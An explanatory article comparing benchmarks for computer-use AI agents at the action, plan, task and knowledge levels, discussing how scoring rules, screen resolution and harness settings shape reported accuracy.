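# How benchmarks for computer-use agents differ: action-level, plan-level, task-level and knowledge-level tests

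## What does a computer-use agent do, and at which four levels is it tested?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by operating software through the windows, menus and buttons of its graphical interface. The user types an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent moves the mouse and presses the keys. Most such agents run on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, including text that specifies actions. Such an agent needs no special connection to the program it operates, so in principle it can work in any application that a person can use. It can also make the mistakes a beginner makes, such as clicking just beside a button or accepting a default setting that does not suit the job.

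Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks for computer use vary widely in how much of the work they cover. In some, the model gets one screenshot and must output the point where it would click. In others, an agent gets a running computer and perhaps 200 steps, and a program checks the outcome. Both kinds are scored as percentages, which are easy to confuse.

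### The loop of screenshot and action

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux, describes an agent's work as a loop. At each step, the agent receives the instruction and an observation, usually a screenshot, and produces an action, such as a click at the point (300, 540). The computer carries out the action, and the agent receives a new observation. The loop runs until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit.

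Formally, a computer-use task is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. It has sets of states S, observations O and actions A. A transition function T: S × A → S gives the state that follows each action, and a reward function R: S × A → [0, 1] gives the score. The process is partially observable because the state is everything in the machine, including files on the disk and settings in closed dialogs, while the agent receives only a view of it. For example, a document that looks right on the screen may still be unsaved.

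Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, the report on a model that ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained for this work, add written reasoning to the loop. Before each action the model writes a "thought", so that a run has the form

instruction, (o₁, t₁, a₁), (o₂, t₂, a₂), …, (oₙ, tₙ, aₙ)

where o is a screenshot, t a thought and a an action. The record of such a run is its trajectory. Screenshots use up much of the input that a model can process at once, so UI-TARS receives only the most recent ones, together with all its earlier thoughts and actions. A figure that appeared on an early screen is therefore lost to the model unless a thought or an action happened to record it.

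The harness is the software around the model that supplies the screenshots, defines the permitted actions and limits the number of steps. Its settings affect the score. Xie and colleagues stopped their agents after 15 steps. Qin and colleagues report that the larger version of UI-TARS scored 22.7% on the same tasks with 15 steps and 24.6% with 50. A later packaging of the tasks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, includes a prompt that allows 200 steps.

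### What an agent may see and do

The simplest observation an agent can receive is a screenshot alone. Screenshots in OSWorld are 1920 by 1080 pixels, and an icon on a screen of that size may be only 10 pixels across. The agent has to locate a control on the screen from a description such as "the Save button", an ability known as grounding.

Some harnesses also supply the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the elements on the screen that operating systems expose for tools such as screen readers. The raw tree can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), so Xie and colleagues cut it down to each element's type, name, text, position and size. A model can then copy a button's coordinates from the text instead of finding the button in the picture. This removes much of the grounding problem where an application provides a good tree, but not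 all applications do.

An agent's score can depend heavily on its input. OpenAI's GPT-4V completed 5.26% of the OSWorld tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it was also given the accessibility tree, whereas Google's Gemini Pro Vision fell from 5.80% to 3.48%. These models are obsolete, and newer ones do far better from screenshots alone, but comparing two agents is still not very informative if only one of them had the tree.

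The agent uses mouse and keyboard actions: click, double-click, right-click, drag, scroll, type text, and press a key or a combination such as Ctrl+C (a hotkey). On phones, it can also long-press and use the system's back and home buttons. Harnesses usually add a few actions that don't interact with the screen. An OSWorld agent can wait or declare the task done or infeasible, and UI-TARS can also ask the user to step in, for instance when a site requires a login.

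Two details of the action list affect what a score means. Agents in OSWorld write their actions as Python code, which may contain a loop, so a single "step" can include dozens of key presses, and step counts from different harnesses are not directly comparable. Xie and colleagues point out that earlier web benchmarks left out operations such as right-clicking or clicking with Ctrl held down, which limited what any agent could do on them.

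### Recorded screens and running systems

One inexpensive way to test an agent is to record a person doing a task and keep the screenshots. The model receives one recorded screen, the task description and often the earlier actions, and has to supply the next action. Qin and colleagues describe a common scoring rule that counts the answer as correct only if both the type of action and its details (the typed text, the direction of a scroll) match the recording. Such a test runs quickly, gives every model identical conditions and ties each error to a particular step.

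Software usually offers several ways to do the same thing. If the recording shows a file being saved through the File menu, a model that presses Ctrl+S is marked wrong even though that also saves the file. Xie and colleagues' main complaint about recorded demonstrations is that the scoring assumes one solution per task and penalises correct alternatives. Each item also begins from the recorded screen, even after a wrong answer. This can favour the model, because an early mistake does not spoil the later steps, or count against it, because it has no chance to notice the mistake and undo it.

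A live test uses a running system, normally a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software that the tester can restore to a saved state. In an example from OSWorld's documentation, the task starts with the Chrome browser open on a particular web page, and the agent has to save the page to the desktop as a PDF without margins. When the agent stops, the checker (the program that decides whether the task is complete) fetches the file and compares it with a PDF made from the same web address, without checking the steps the agent took.

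Live tests take a lot of work to build. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 working hours on OSWorld's tasks and wrote 134 different checking functions. Live tests can also become outdated when web pages change, and each OSWorld task file records how likely that is. The work involved limits how many live tests larger benchmarks include. *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has 8,123 items across six platforms, of which 7,156 use still screenshots and 967 run live.

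### The four levels and where they came from

The division into four levels comes from *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025 and was revised in February 2026. The paper sorts earlier benchmarks into three groups and puts its own in a fourth.

According to Shi and colleagues, action-level benchmarks measure how precisely an agent performs low-level operations, which include mouse and keyboard input and, above all, finding the right element. Their examples include ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of high-resolution screenshots from professional software. Plan-level benchmarks, such as VideoGUI, which draws its tasks from instructional videos, test how an agent breaks a goal down into subtasks and steps. Task-level benchmarks, such as OSWorld and its Android counterpart AndroidWorld, measure whether an agent completes real tasks in an interactive environment.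 Knowledge-level benchmarks measure whether a model knows how interfaces behave, separately, as far as possible, from its skill at grounding, planning or reasoning. To separate them, Shi and colleagues draw a red box around the relevant control, so that the model doesn't have to find it, and offer a fixed set of answers.

This scheme takes up a few paragraphs in a paper's review of earlier work, written to show what a new benchmark would add. It was never meant as a theory of the abilities involved, and the paper does not apply it quite consistently. The text presents VideoGUI as the example of plan-level testing, but the comparison table gives its scope as "Task". The table also lists MMBench-GUI under "Knowledge". That label fits only the 3,582 multiple-choice questions about screenshots, which make up 44% of the benchmark's items. Another 3,574 are grounding items, and the remaining 967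 are whole tasks.

A single item can also be hard to assign to one level. In some GUI Knowledge Bench questions, the model picks the correct order for a shuffled set of steps, which looks much like planning. Shi and colleagues answer that the steps are already given, so the model only has to recognise the procedure, not devise it. That distinction is reasonable, though a model that could plan well would presumably also do well on these questions. The levels are best read as describing how much of the work an item covers, and one benchmark can have items at several levels.

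Other researchers divide the field differently. Qin and colleagues distinguish perception, grounding, offline agent capability and online agent capability, where "offline" means recorded screens and "online" means a running system. Wang and colleagues use four levels of increasing difficulty, with separate levels for tasks in one application and tasks across several. The schemes correspond roughly as follows.

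| What the model has to do | Shi and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a screen | Knowledge | Perception | Content understanding |
| Locate a control | Action | Grounding | Element grounding |
| Break a goal into steps | Plan | No separate test | No separate test |
| Give the next action on a recorded screen | Plan and action mixed | Offline agent | No separate test |
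| Finish a task in a running system | Task | Online agent | Task automation (one application), task collaboration (several) |

The UI-TARS scheme is clearer about how a test is run, which the term "plan-level" doesn't specify. The GUI Knowledge Bench scheme is more useful for investigating why an agent failed, because it treats planning as a separate category.

### One task at all four levels

One OSWorld task shows how the levels differ. The agent has to convert comma-separated text into a table in LibreOffice Writer, a free word processor. The menu command is Table, Convert, Text to Table, which opens a dialog where the user chooses the separator. The LibreOffice help page *Convert Text to Table* lists four choices: Tabs, Semicolons, Paragraph, and Other, which has a box for typing any character, such as a comma. Each paragraph becomes a row, and the separator divides it into columns. If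 the user leaves the setting on Tabs and the text contains no tabs, the result should be a single-column table with all the commas still in it.

An action-level item built on this dialog would consist of a screenshot and an instruction such as "click the Other option". The model returns coordinates and passes if the point falls inside the rectangle that an annotator drew around the option. Even an item like this can require some knowledge. Wang and colleagues write two kinds of instruction for each control, one describing its appearance and position and the other its function, and "use a character of my own choosing" is harder to follow than "the lowest button in the group".

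At the plan level, the model would receive the goal and perhaps the opening screen, and write the steps without performing them: select the text, open the dialog through the menu, choose Other, type a comma, confirm, save.

A knowledge-level item would show the dialog with a red box around "Other" and offer several descriptions of what the option does. The model passes if it chooses the one saying that the option separates columns at a character the user types.

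In the task-level test, the agent gets the open document and has to do the whole job, and then a checker inspects the file. OSWorld's library of checkers includes a function that compares the tables in two documents, which suits this job. Whether the agent must remember to save depends on the benchmark. In another Writer task from OSWorld, whose file is on Hugging Face, the checker brings the window forward and presses Ctrl+S itself before inspecting the document. A Writer task in *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer benchmark that spans several platforms, instead ends with the instruction "Save when done".

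An agent could pass any three of these tests and fail the fourth. For example, it might pick the right description of Other, write a correct plan and click the option when told to, but still fail the live task because it selects only half the text or presses OK before typing the comma. The three smaller tests did not require it to keep track of its own progress.

An agent may fail the action-level item by clicking a few pixels off target, which earns no credit on a still screenshot. In the running program, it gets a new screenshot after the same mistake, sees that the setting hasn't changed, and can try again or reach the option with the keyboard.

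An agent can fail only the plan test when its plan is sound but differs from the expected one. For example, it might propose to replace every comma with a semicolon and then choose Semicolons. That works, but a scorer with a single list of reference steps could mark it down.

It is harder to say how often an agent completes a task but fails the matching knowledge question. A model might have learned the sequence of clicks from a tutorial and carry it out correctly without being able to identify what the option does. Shi and colleagues found no such case when they tested five models on 39 questions paired with matching tasks, but that is a small sample.

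They also report that UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small successor to the original UI-TARS, never completed the comma task, even with 32 attempts. In the trajectory they print, the agent reaches the dialog, notes that "Tabs" is already selected and concludes that this "perfectly matches our need to separate by commas". They then added a hint giving the menu path and the separator to choose. The hint was slightly wrong, because it named a "Comma" option that the help page does not list, but the agent went to Other and finished the task.

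Shi and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of knowledge, both of what the separator option is for and of the need to set it. The agent could evidently click well enough. But their hint included both a step of the plan and a fact about the dialog, so the agent's success with the hint doesn't show which of the two it had been missing. To find out, one would have to give the same agent each piece separately.

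## How do action-level benchmarks test whether an agent clicks in the right place?

The small UI-TARS model that failed the comma task clicked accurately on the controls it chose. Action-level benchmarks measure that ability separately, by counting how often the point a model picks falls inside the bounding box, the rectangle an annotator drew around the correct control.

In *SeeClick*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) called the resulting percentage "click accuracy". They used it for ScreenSpot, a benchmark covering phones, desktop computers and websites. Most later grounding benchmarks have kept the same rule.

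### The point-in-box rule

Nayak, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *UI-Vision*, write the rule as a formula. If the box for item i runs from x_min to x_max across the screen and from y_min to y_max down it, a prediction (xᵢ, yᵢ) scores

correctᵢ = 1 if x_min ≤ xᵢ ≤ x_max and y_min ≤ yᵢ ≤ y_max, otherwise 0

and over N items

accuracy = (correct₁ + correct₂ + … + correct_N) / N

Some models return a box of their own instead of a point, in which case testers use its centre.

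Suppose the instruction is "save the file" and the Save button occupies the box from (620, 200) to (660, 240). A click at (648, 214) is correct, but a click at (665, 214) is five pixels too far to the right and scores zero, the same as a click in the opposite corner of the screen.

This button covers about 0.08% of a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, while a button with the same number of pixels covers about 0.01% of a 5120 by 2880 screen. The item is often harder on the larger screen because many models work from a reduced copy of the screenshot. Without that reduction, it would in principle be no harder, since the model would still have 20 pixels of leeway on each side of the centre. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) reports that the providers of the commercial models it tested shrink large screenshots without telling the user, Anthropic to 1,568 pixels or less and OpenAI to about 1,024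 on the long side. When both screenshots are reduced to a width of 1,568 pixels, the button is still 33 pixels wide on the smaller screen but only 12 on the larger one. There, the model has to click within about six pixels of the centre of an icon that has lost most of its detail.

A model that clicked at random would be right about 2% of the time on ScreenSpot and less than 0.1% of the time on its harder successor, ScreenSpot-Pro, because those are the average shares of the screen that the targets cover. Several well-known models have scored close to zero on such tests.

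### From ScreenSpot to ScreenSpot-Pro

ScreenSpot has 1,272 items from iOS, Android, macOS, Windows and the web. Four graduate students in computer science took screenshots while using their devices as usual, drew boxes around controls that people often use, and wrote an English command for each. The best model at release was SeeClick, which Cheng and colleagues had trained on about a million examples, mostly from interfaces. It scored 53.4%, while OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 16.2%. Targets with text were much easier to find than icons and other wordless controls. In desktop programs, SeeClick found 72.2% of the text targets and 30.0% of the others.

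Some of the errors came from the benchmark itself. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OS-ATLAS*, found instructions that referred to things not on the screen, boxes in the wrong place, near-duplicate questions, and questions with several right answers but only one of them boxed. Their corrected version, ScreenSpot-v2, has the same number of items, but they changed 63 of the 436 web items, 28 of the 334 desktop items and 53 of the 502 phone items, or 11% of the total. Some of these changes only reworded an instruction, so the share of items with real faults was lower.

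The corrections changed SeeClick's score in each category by about two points at most. Bad labels matter more for models that are nearly always right, and such models soon appeared. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists several models at about 91% on ScreenSpot-v2, including one version of UI-TARS and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B. By then the benchmark could no longer distinguish well between the leading models.

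Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *ScreenSpot-Pro*. They objected that ScreenSpot's screenshots often show only part of the screen and mostly come from everyday applications. Its 1,581 items come from 23 professional and office programs, such as AutoCAD, Photoshop, MATLAB and Excel, and from the ordinary functions of Windows, macOS and Linux. People with at least five years' experience of a program recorded the items during their normal work. They pressed a shortcut key to take a screenshot, then immediately drew the box and wrote the instruction. If they had two monitors, the screenshot covered both.

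The average target in ScreenSpot-Pro takes up 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports that the largest screenshots in ScreenSpot-Pro are 5120 by 2880 pixels, while most of those in ScreenSpot-v2 are below 2560 by 1440. It also counts 1,555 items in ScreenSpot-Pro and 1,269 in ScreenSpot-v2, slightly fewer than the original papers do, so different teams may not be using exactly the same items to calculate their scores.

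When the benchmark was released, the best model was OS-Atlas-7B, from Wu and colleagues, with 18.9%. It found 28.1% of the text targets and 4.0% of the icons. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.8%. Li and colleagues count a target as an icon only if it has no text label, and 37% of the items meet this definition. They suggest that icons in professional software are so difficult because a toolbar may hold too many functions to label, designers expect users to know the symbols already, and many of the symbols rarely appear on the web pages from which models learn.

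A model's coordinate format can be too coarse for small targets. SeeClick gives each coordinate as a fraction of the screen with two decimal places. On a screen 5,120 pixels wide, 0.12 means pixel 614 and 0.13 means pixel 666, so the model can't click a button between pixels 620 and 660, even if it recognises the button. SeeClick scored 1.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The format can't fully explain that score, because a smaller version of OS-Atlas that used a scale ten times finer reached only 3.7%.

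ScreenSpot-Pro's realism is debatable. The people who recorded it turned off display scaling, which enlarges text and controls on high-resolution monitors, though many owners of such monitors leave it on. Xie, Deng and colleagues argue that the benchmark is artificially difficult because it uses extreme resolutions that are rare in ordinary use. On UI-Vision, a benchmark of 83 open-source desktop programs, however, Nayak and colleagues found that resolution had little effect on accuracy, while small targets and crowded screens lowered it a great deal. Models did worst on creative programs such as Blender and GIMP, where screens averaged 112 labelled controls with an average area of 418 square pixels (roughly 20 by 20). They did best on entertainment programs such as VLC Media Player, where screens averaged 63 controls of about twice that area.

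### Instructions that do not name the control

An instruction such as "click Save" is easy to follow when the word is printed on the button. UI-Vision has 5,479 grounding queries, some of which give the control's name and some its function, such as "Save the current document or data". Describing the function instead of giving the name made little difference to models trained on interfaces. The larger UI-TARS, which had the best overall result, found 31.4% of the controls from their names and 30.5% from their functions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, dropped from 9.5% to 7.7%. Nayak and colleagues attribute the specialised models' smaller drop to their training, which had included descriptions of functions.

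*UI-E2I-Synth* (2025) introduced UI-I2E-Bench, which gives more weight to implicit instructions. These leave the model to infer which control they refer to, such as "Go back to the last page" when the control is an unlabelled arrow. A partly automatic process generated the benchmark's 1,477 instructions for websites, Windows and Android, and people then reviewed them. Its targets are smaller than ScreenSpot's. All items are labelled by type of control and by whether the instruction is implicit, so a tester can check whether a model fails mainly on implicit instructions or on, say, checkboxes.

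Agents sometimes click in the wrong place because they lack knowledge of the software rather than because they aim badly. Xie, Deng and colleagues showed this with OSWorld-G, a set of 564 items built on screenshots from earlier agents' runs in OSWorld. They wrote each instruction in two versions, the second of which requires no experience of software. For example, one instruction reads "Open the filter function for search settings", and its second version tells the model to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Models generally scored higher on the second version. With this simpler wording, a 7-billion-parameter model that the team had trained did about as well as the 72-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS. The larger model's advantage on the original instructions may therefore have come mostly from knowing what icons and menus are for.

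The language of the instruction can also affect a model's score. Li and colleagues supply each ScreenSpot-Pro instruction in both English and Chinese. UGround, another specialised grounding model, scored 16.5% with the English instructions and 7.7% with the Chinese ones.

### Left, right, above and inside

Interfaces often contain several identical controls, such as a row of delete buttons, and an instruction may have to identify one by its position. UI-Vision includes queries like "What is directly above the 'Exit' button?", and no model got more than 15% of them right. A model may score low because it misunderstands "above", or because it understands the word but fails to hit the control.

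Jahin and Parvez designed GUI-Primitives to separate these explanations. Its 994 items form 497 pairs. Both items in a pair use the same screenshot and the same reference point, but one might ask for the button to the left of Save and the other for the button to the right of it. The correct answer to one item is thus the wrong candidate in the other, and a model that always clicks the most eye-catching control gets only one of the two. The pairs cover seven spatial relations:

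- left or right
- above or below
- inside or outside a panel
- in the same row or the same column
- nearest or farthest
- first or second in a list
- visible or partly hidden

The best of the 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, was right on 31% of the items, and GPT-5 on 27%. Human annotators picked the correct candidate 97% of the time, but they chose between only two candidates, while the models had the whole screen. Most of the models' failures came from not finding either candidate, since between 60% and 92% of their clicks landed on neither. When the models did click on a candidate, they usually picked the right one for left and right, above and below, nearest and farthest, and position in a list, but they did no better than chance for "inside" and "hidden".

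Jahin and Parvez then drew numbered marks on the two candidates and asked models for a number instead of a point. GPT-5 rose from 30% to 87%, which is strong evidence that it understood the spatial relations. OS-Atlas rose from 10% to 52% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 22% to 57%, but these gains are weaker evidence because guessing between two candidates would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 40%, which is worse than guessing, so something other than its understanding of spatial words probably affected its answers.

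The benchmark has 290 items on real screenshots, taken from UI-Vision, and 704 on artificial ones. Every model scored close to zero on the real screenshots. Nayak and colleagues had found accuracies of up to 15% for older models on their own spatial queries, which come from the same collection of programs. The items are different, so the results don't contradict each other. But the benchmark's team had to convert coordinates between several formats and image sizes, and it noted anomalies in some models' coordinates. It would be worth ruling out a conversion error before treating the near-zero scores as a measure of ability.

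### Exact positions and exact states

Some operations need much more precision than pressing a button. In one OSWorld-G item, the model must place the text cursor between the word "person" and the number "1", so the target box is only the narrow gap between two characters. About a quarter of the benchmark's items involve such text positions or small parts like sliders and table cells. The screenshots are of ordinary size, at most 1920 by 1080 pixels, so the difficulty comes from the operation itself. Annotators spent about half an hour on each item and tested the answers in the real software. Seed1.5-VL, the best model overall in May 2025, scored 73.9% on items that involve matching visible text but only 47.0% on the fine operations.

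A single box is not enough to test sliders and similar controls. If the instruction is to set the volume to 70%, a click anywhere on the slider falls inside its box, but on a slider 200 pixels long, each percentage point is only two pixels wide. *FineState-Bench* (2025) gives each item an exact target state and two boxes, so a tester can score finding the control separately from setting it. The set in the later version of the paper, *FineState-Bench* (2026), has 2,209 items: 810 from desktop programs, 701 from websites and 698 from phones.

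The 2025 paper concludes that agents' main weakness is finding things on the screen, and that planning is a lesser problem. It also argues that coarser benchmarks have made agents look better than they are, which is plausible for any test that would accept a click anywhere on the slider. The conclusion about agents' main weakness is harder to establish with items like these, because an instruction that spells out the desired state leaves the agent little to plan.

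### How scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have risen

The early gains came largely from cropping the screenshot around the likely target. Li and colleagues had OS-Atlas-7B make a first guess, cropped an area of 1024 by 1024 pixels around it, and ran the model again on that crop with the same question. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 40.2% with no further training. A smaller crop of 512 by 512 pixels gave only 25.1%, probably because it removed too much of the surroundings. Using GPT-4o to suggest where the control was likely to be raised the score to 48.1%, even though GPT-4o was almost never right when it had to locate the control itself.

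Guided search, which gives the model a closer view of the screen, raised OS-Atlas-7B's score more on text (from 28.1% to 64.1%) than on icons (from 4.0% to 22.4%). This fits the view that models often fail to interpret an icon even when it is clearly visible.

Later methods refined the same idea. *GUI-Spotlight* (October 2025) describes a model that was trained to narrow its focus step by step and scored 52.8%. Jahin and Parvez cite RegionFocus, which scored 61.6% with a larger Qwen model by zooming in repeatedly.

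The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, whose launch Fortune (2026) covered on 3 September. OpenAI reports them as "no tools" scores, so the models could not use a tool to crop or zoom. The score for Claude Fable 5 comes from Mythos, a version of that model with fewer safeguards.

| Date | Model or method | Accuracy | Zooming or cropping | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
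| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 0.8% | No | Li and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | No | Li and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B with a second look at a crop | 40.2% | Yes | Li and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B with search guided by GPT-4o | 48.1% | Yes | Li and colleagues |
| May 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 47.6% | No | Xie, Deng and colleagues |
| 2025 | RegionFocus with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.6% | Yes | Jahin and Parvez |
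| October 2025 | GUI-Spotlight | 52.8% | Yes | *GUI-Spotlight* |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | No | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Mythos) | 87.3% | No | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | No | OpenAI |

Cropping alone added 21 points in one case, so scores with and without it are not comparable. Even so, GPT-6 Astra without such help scored 31 points higher than RegionFocus, the best assisted system in the table. The table does not include every assisted system from 2025. OpenAI tested its own models at several levels of reasoning effort and reports the highest score. It publishes only overall figures, which don't show whether icons are still harder than text.

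### Faulty items, near misses and missing actions

GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, missing about 115 of the 1,581 items. If 3% of the items had a wrong box or an ambiguous instruction, those faults could account for 47 of the misses. At least two annotators reviewed every item, so ScreenSpot-Pro may well have fewer faults than the original ScreenSpot. Even with perfect labels, a score this high on a test of this size has a margin of error of about ±1.3 points. A lead of one or two points at the top of the ranking is therefore weak evidence that one model clicks more accurately than another.

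Instructions with several valid answers are a more awkward problem than misplaced boxes. A dialog may close with either a Close button or a cross in the corner, but the annotator has boxed only one. Li and colleagues revised such instructions until only one control fitted. That makes the scoring fairer, but it also removes a difficulty that agents face in practice, where instructions are often vague and any control that works is acceptable.

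Under the point-in-box rule, a click just outside the target scores zero, the same as one far away. Cheng and colleagues found that most of SeeClick's wrong answers were close to the target, which suggests that the model had recognised the control but misjudged its exact position. Jahin and Parvez therefore also report a looser score, which accepts any point whose distance from the target's centre is at most twice the target's diagonal. For the 40-pixel Save button, that means a radius of 113 pixels, enough to include several neighbouring buttons. A high loose score shows that a model found roughly the right part of the screen, but not that it identified the right control.

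Nearly all of these items test one click. To select a sentence or move a slider by its handle, an agent has to press at the right point and release at another. OSWorld-G's text items each require only one cursor position, and GUI-Primitives leaves drags for a later version. UI-Vision tests drags in a separate part, where the model has to work out the next action in a recorded task. It counts a drag as correct if both ends are close enough to those in the recording. In early 2025 the best model got 3.1% of drags right, compared with 19.7% of clicks. The drag score also depends on choosing the right action, so it doesn't measure aim alone, but a ScreenSpot-Pro score doesn't measure dragging at all.

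A wrong click on a still screenshot also has no consequences. In a running program, an agent can easily recover from clicking the empty space beside Save, but clicking a Delete button beside Save could destroy the user's work. An action-level benchmark gives both clicks a score of zero. Xie, Deng and colleagues report that a better grounding model helps agents finish more tasks in OSWorld. The size of that benefit depends partly on which mistakes the model prevents.

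OSWorld-G covers one small part of this problem with 54 impossible instructions, such as a request to open the Firefox browser when nothing on the screen refers to Firefox. The right response is to refuse, since clicking on something else may make a change that the agent can't undo. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.9% of these instructions, more than any other model tested. Eight of the 13 models never refused. Because these items make up almost a tenth of the benchmark, a model that always clicks somewhere can't score above 90.4%, even if it gets every other item right.

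## How do plan-level benchmarks test whether an agent can break a goal into steps?

Plan-level benchmarks test whether an agent can work out the steps when given only a goal, such as setting an alarm for 6 a.m. on Saturdays. Users tend to give agents instructions like this, while action-level items usually name or describe the control to use. Some plan-level benchmarks ask a model to write out the subtasks or steps. Others show it one screen from a recorded task and ask for the next action, which is easier to score but tests planning and clicking together.

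### VideoGUI's three stages

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) took the tasks in *VideoGUI* from YouTube tutorials, reasoning that people rarely need help with something as simple as inserting a slide. The tutorials cover 11 applications for creating media (PowerPoint, Runway and Stable Diffusion), editing it (Photoshop, Premiere Pro, After Effects, CapCut and DaVinci Resolve) and browsing it (YouTube, VLC Player and Web Stock). Five participants watched the videos and reproduced the effects while software logged their clicks and key presses. They then described each goal and divided their work into subtasks. This produced 86 full tasks, averaging 22.7 actions each, and 92 short ones that need no high-level plan.

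The benchmark tests three stages separately:

- **High-level planning.** The model sees the finished result, such as an edited photo or a video transition, and lists the subtasks that would produce it. In other versions it gets a written description of the goal, alone or with the result.
- **Mid-level planning.** The model gets one subtask in words and a screenshot of the starting point, and writes the sequence of actions, naming the control for each.
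- **Single actions.** The model gets one described action, such as clicking the Insert button, and carries it out.

In one PowerPoint example, the finished slide contains a 3D model of a dog. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Pro Vision both worked out the subtasks, but only GPT-4o recognised the animation as PowerPoint's Morph transition. At the next stage, Gemini added unnecessary formatting steps.

Because a good plan can take many forms, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to compare each plan with the human one and score it from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (almost correct). The planning percentages are these scores divided by five, so 53.5% is an average score, not the share of plans that were right. GPT-4-Turbo was also one of the models tested, and it came second to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, at both planning stages. Both models may have benefited if the judge favoured plans in its own style.

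Scoring single actions doesn't require a judge. A click counts if it lands within 100 pixels of the recorded point, and a drag counts if its start and end points are both that close to the recorded ones. For typing, a small simulator runs the model's code and compares the keys pressed with the expected ones. For scrolling, the model answers a multiple-choice question about whether to scroll up, down or not at all to see a given element.

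| Model (2024) | High-level plan from the result | High-level plan from text | Mid-level plan | Single actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.1% | 53.6% | 53.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 14.3% | 51.4% | 52.9% | 34.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.7% | 50.8% | 45.6% | 39.4% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.9% | 47.0% | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 5.1% | 46.0% | 35.7% | 28.9% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that planning held these models back more than carrying out actions did, but the table supports this only weakly. The models planned about equally well when given text, and far better than when given the finished result, so the low scores in the first column mostly reflect difficulty in seeing how an effect was made. The action score also overstates how well the models carry out actions, because it is an unweighted average over four kinds of action. GPT-4o got 89.0% for typing and 81.3% for scrolling,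 but only 17.7% for clicks and 2.5% for drags, and two thirds of the recorded actions were left clicks. A small trial in live PowerPoint is better evidence, because a GPT-4o agent finished 20% of subtasks unaided and 50% when given the human-written steps.

These scores are out of date. Newer models score far higher on ScreenSpot-Pro than GPT-4o, the best model here, but their scores on VideoGUI are hard to find. *Bridging VideoQA and Video-Guided Agentic Tasks via Generalized Keyframe Extraction* (2026) introduces VG-GUI-Bench, a more recent test of the same kind. The model gets a tutorial video and must produce one action after another in tasks that average 10.71 steps. The benchmark measures how much the video helps.

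### Choosing the next action on a recorded screen

Tests on recorded trajectories do without a judge, because a program can compare the model's next action with what the person did.

Three datasets are widely used. Mind2Web has 2,350 demonstrations on 137 websites. *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (2025) describes its separate test sets for new tasks, new websites and new subject areas. Li, Bishop and colleagues collected AndroidControl at Google DeepMind for *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024). It has 15,283 demonstrations in 833 Android apps, averaging 5.5 steps each. GUI-Odyssey's tasks each involve several apps. *GUIOdyssey* (2024) reports 7,735 of these tasks across 201 apps and six devices, averaging about 15 steps each.

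Papers that use these datasets report some or all of three measures:

type match = steps with the right type of action / all steps

step success = steps with the right type and the right details / all steps

whole-sequence match = tasks with every step right / all tasks

One AndroidControl task is to add 5 kg of a certain brand of rice to an Amazon shopping cart. Suppose the recording has five steps, and a model matches all but one, where it taps the 1 kg pack instead. Its type match is 100%, its step success is 80%, and its whole-sequence match is zero.

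Whole-sequence match falls quickly as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. Li, Bishop and colleagues calculate that a model that can't recover from mistakes would need to get 99% of steps right to complete 95% of five-step tasks.

Scoring rules also differ between papers. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) counts a step as successful only if the click falls inside the control's box, but it also reports a separate grounding score that accepts any click within 14% of the screen's width from the recorded point, or about 150 pixels on a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide. In *E-ANT* (2024), a click must be on the right element, but any other action only has to be of the right type. Li, Bishop and colleagues treat the system's back command and a tap on the on-screen Back button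 as the same action.

Such choices can change scores considerably. *PAL-UI* (2025) reports 47.1% step success for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AndroidControl when the model has only the goal. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.4% for the same model and setting, but it leaves out the steps that open an app, which may explain part of the difference. Another cause, according to *ScaleTrack* (2025), is that only some teams describe the earlier actions in the annotators' own words. Scores are therefore best compared within one paper.

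The history is also artificial, since it shows a person's correct steps even where the model would have gone wrong. Qu and colleagues partly address this with what they call semi-online evaluation. If the model's action matches the recording, its own action and reasoning go into the history for the next step; otherwise, the recorded step goes in.

### AndroidControl with and without step instructions

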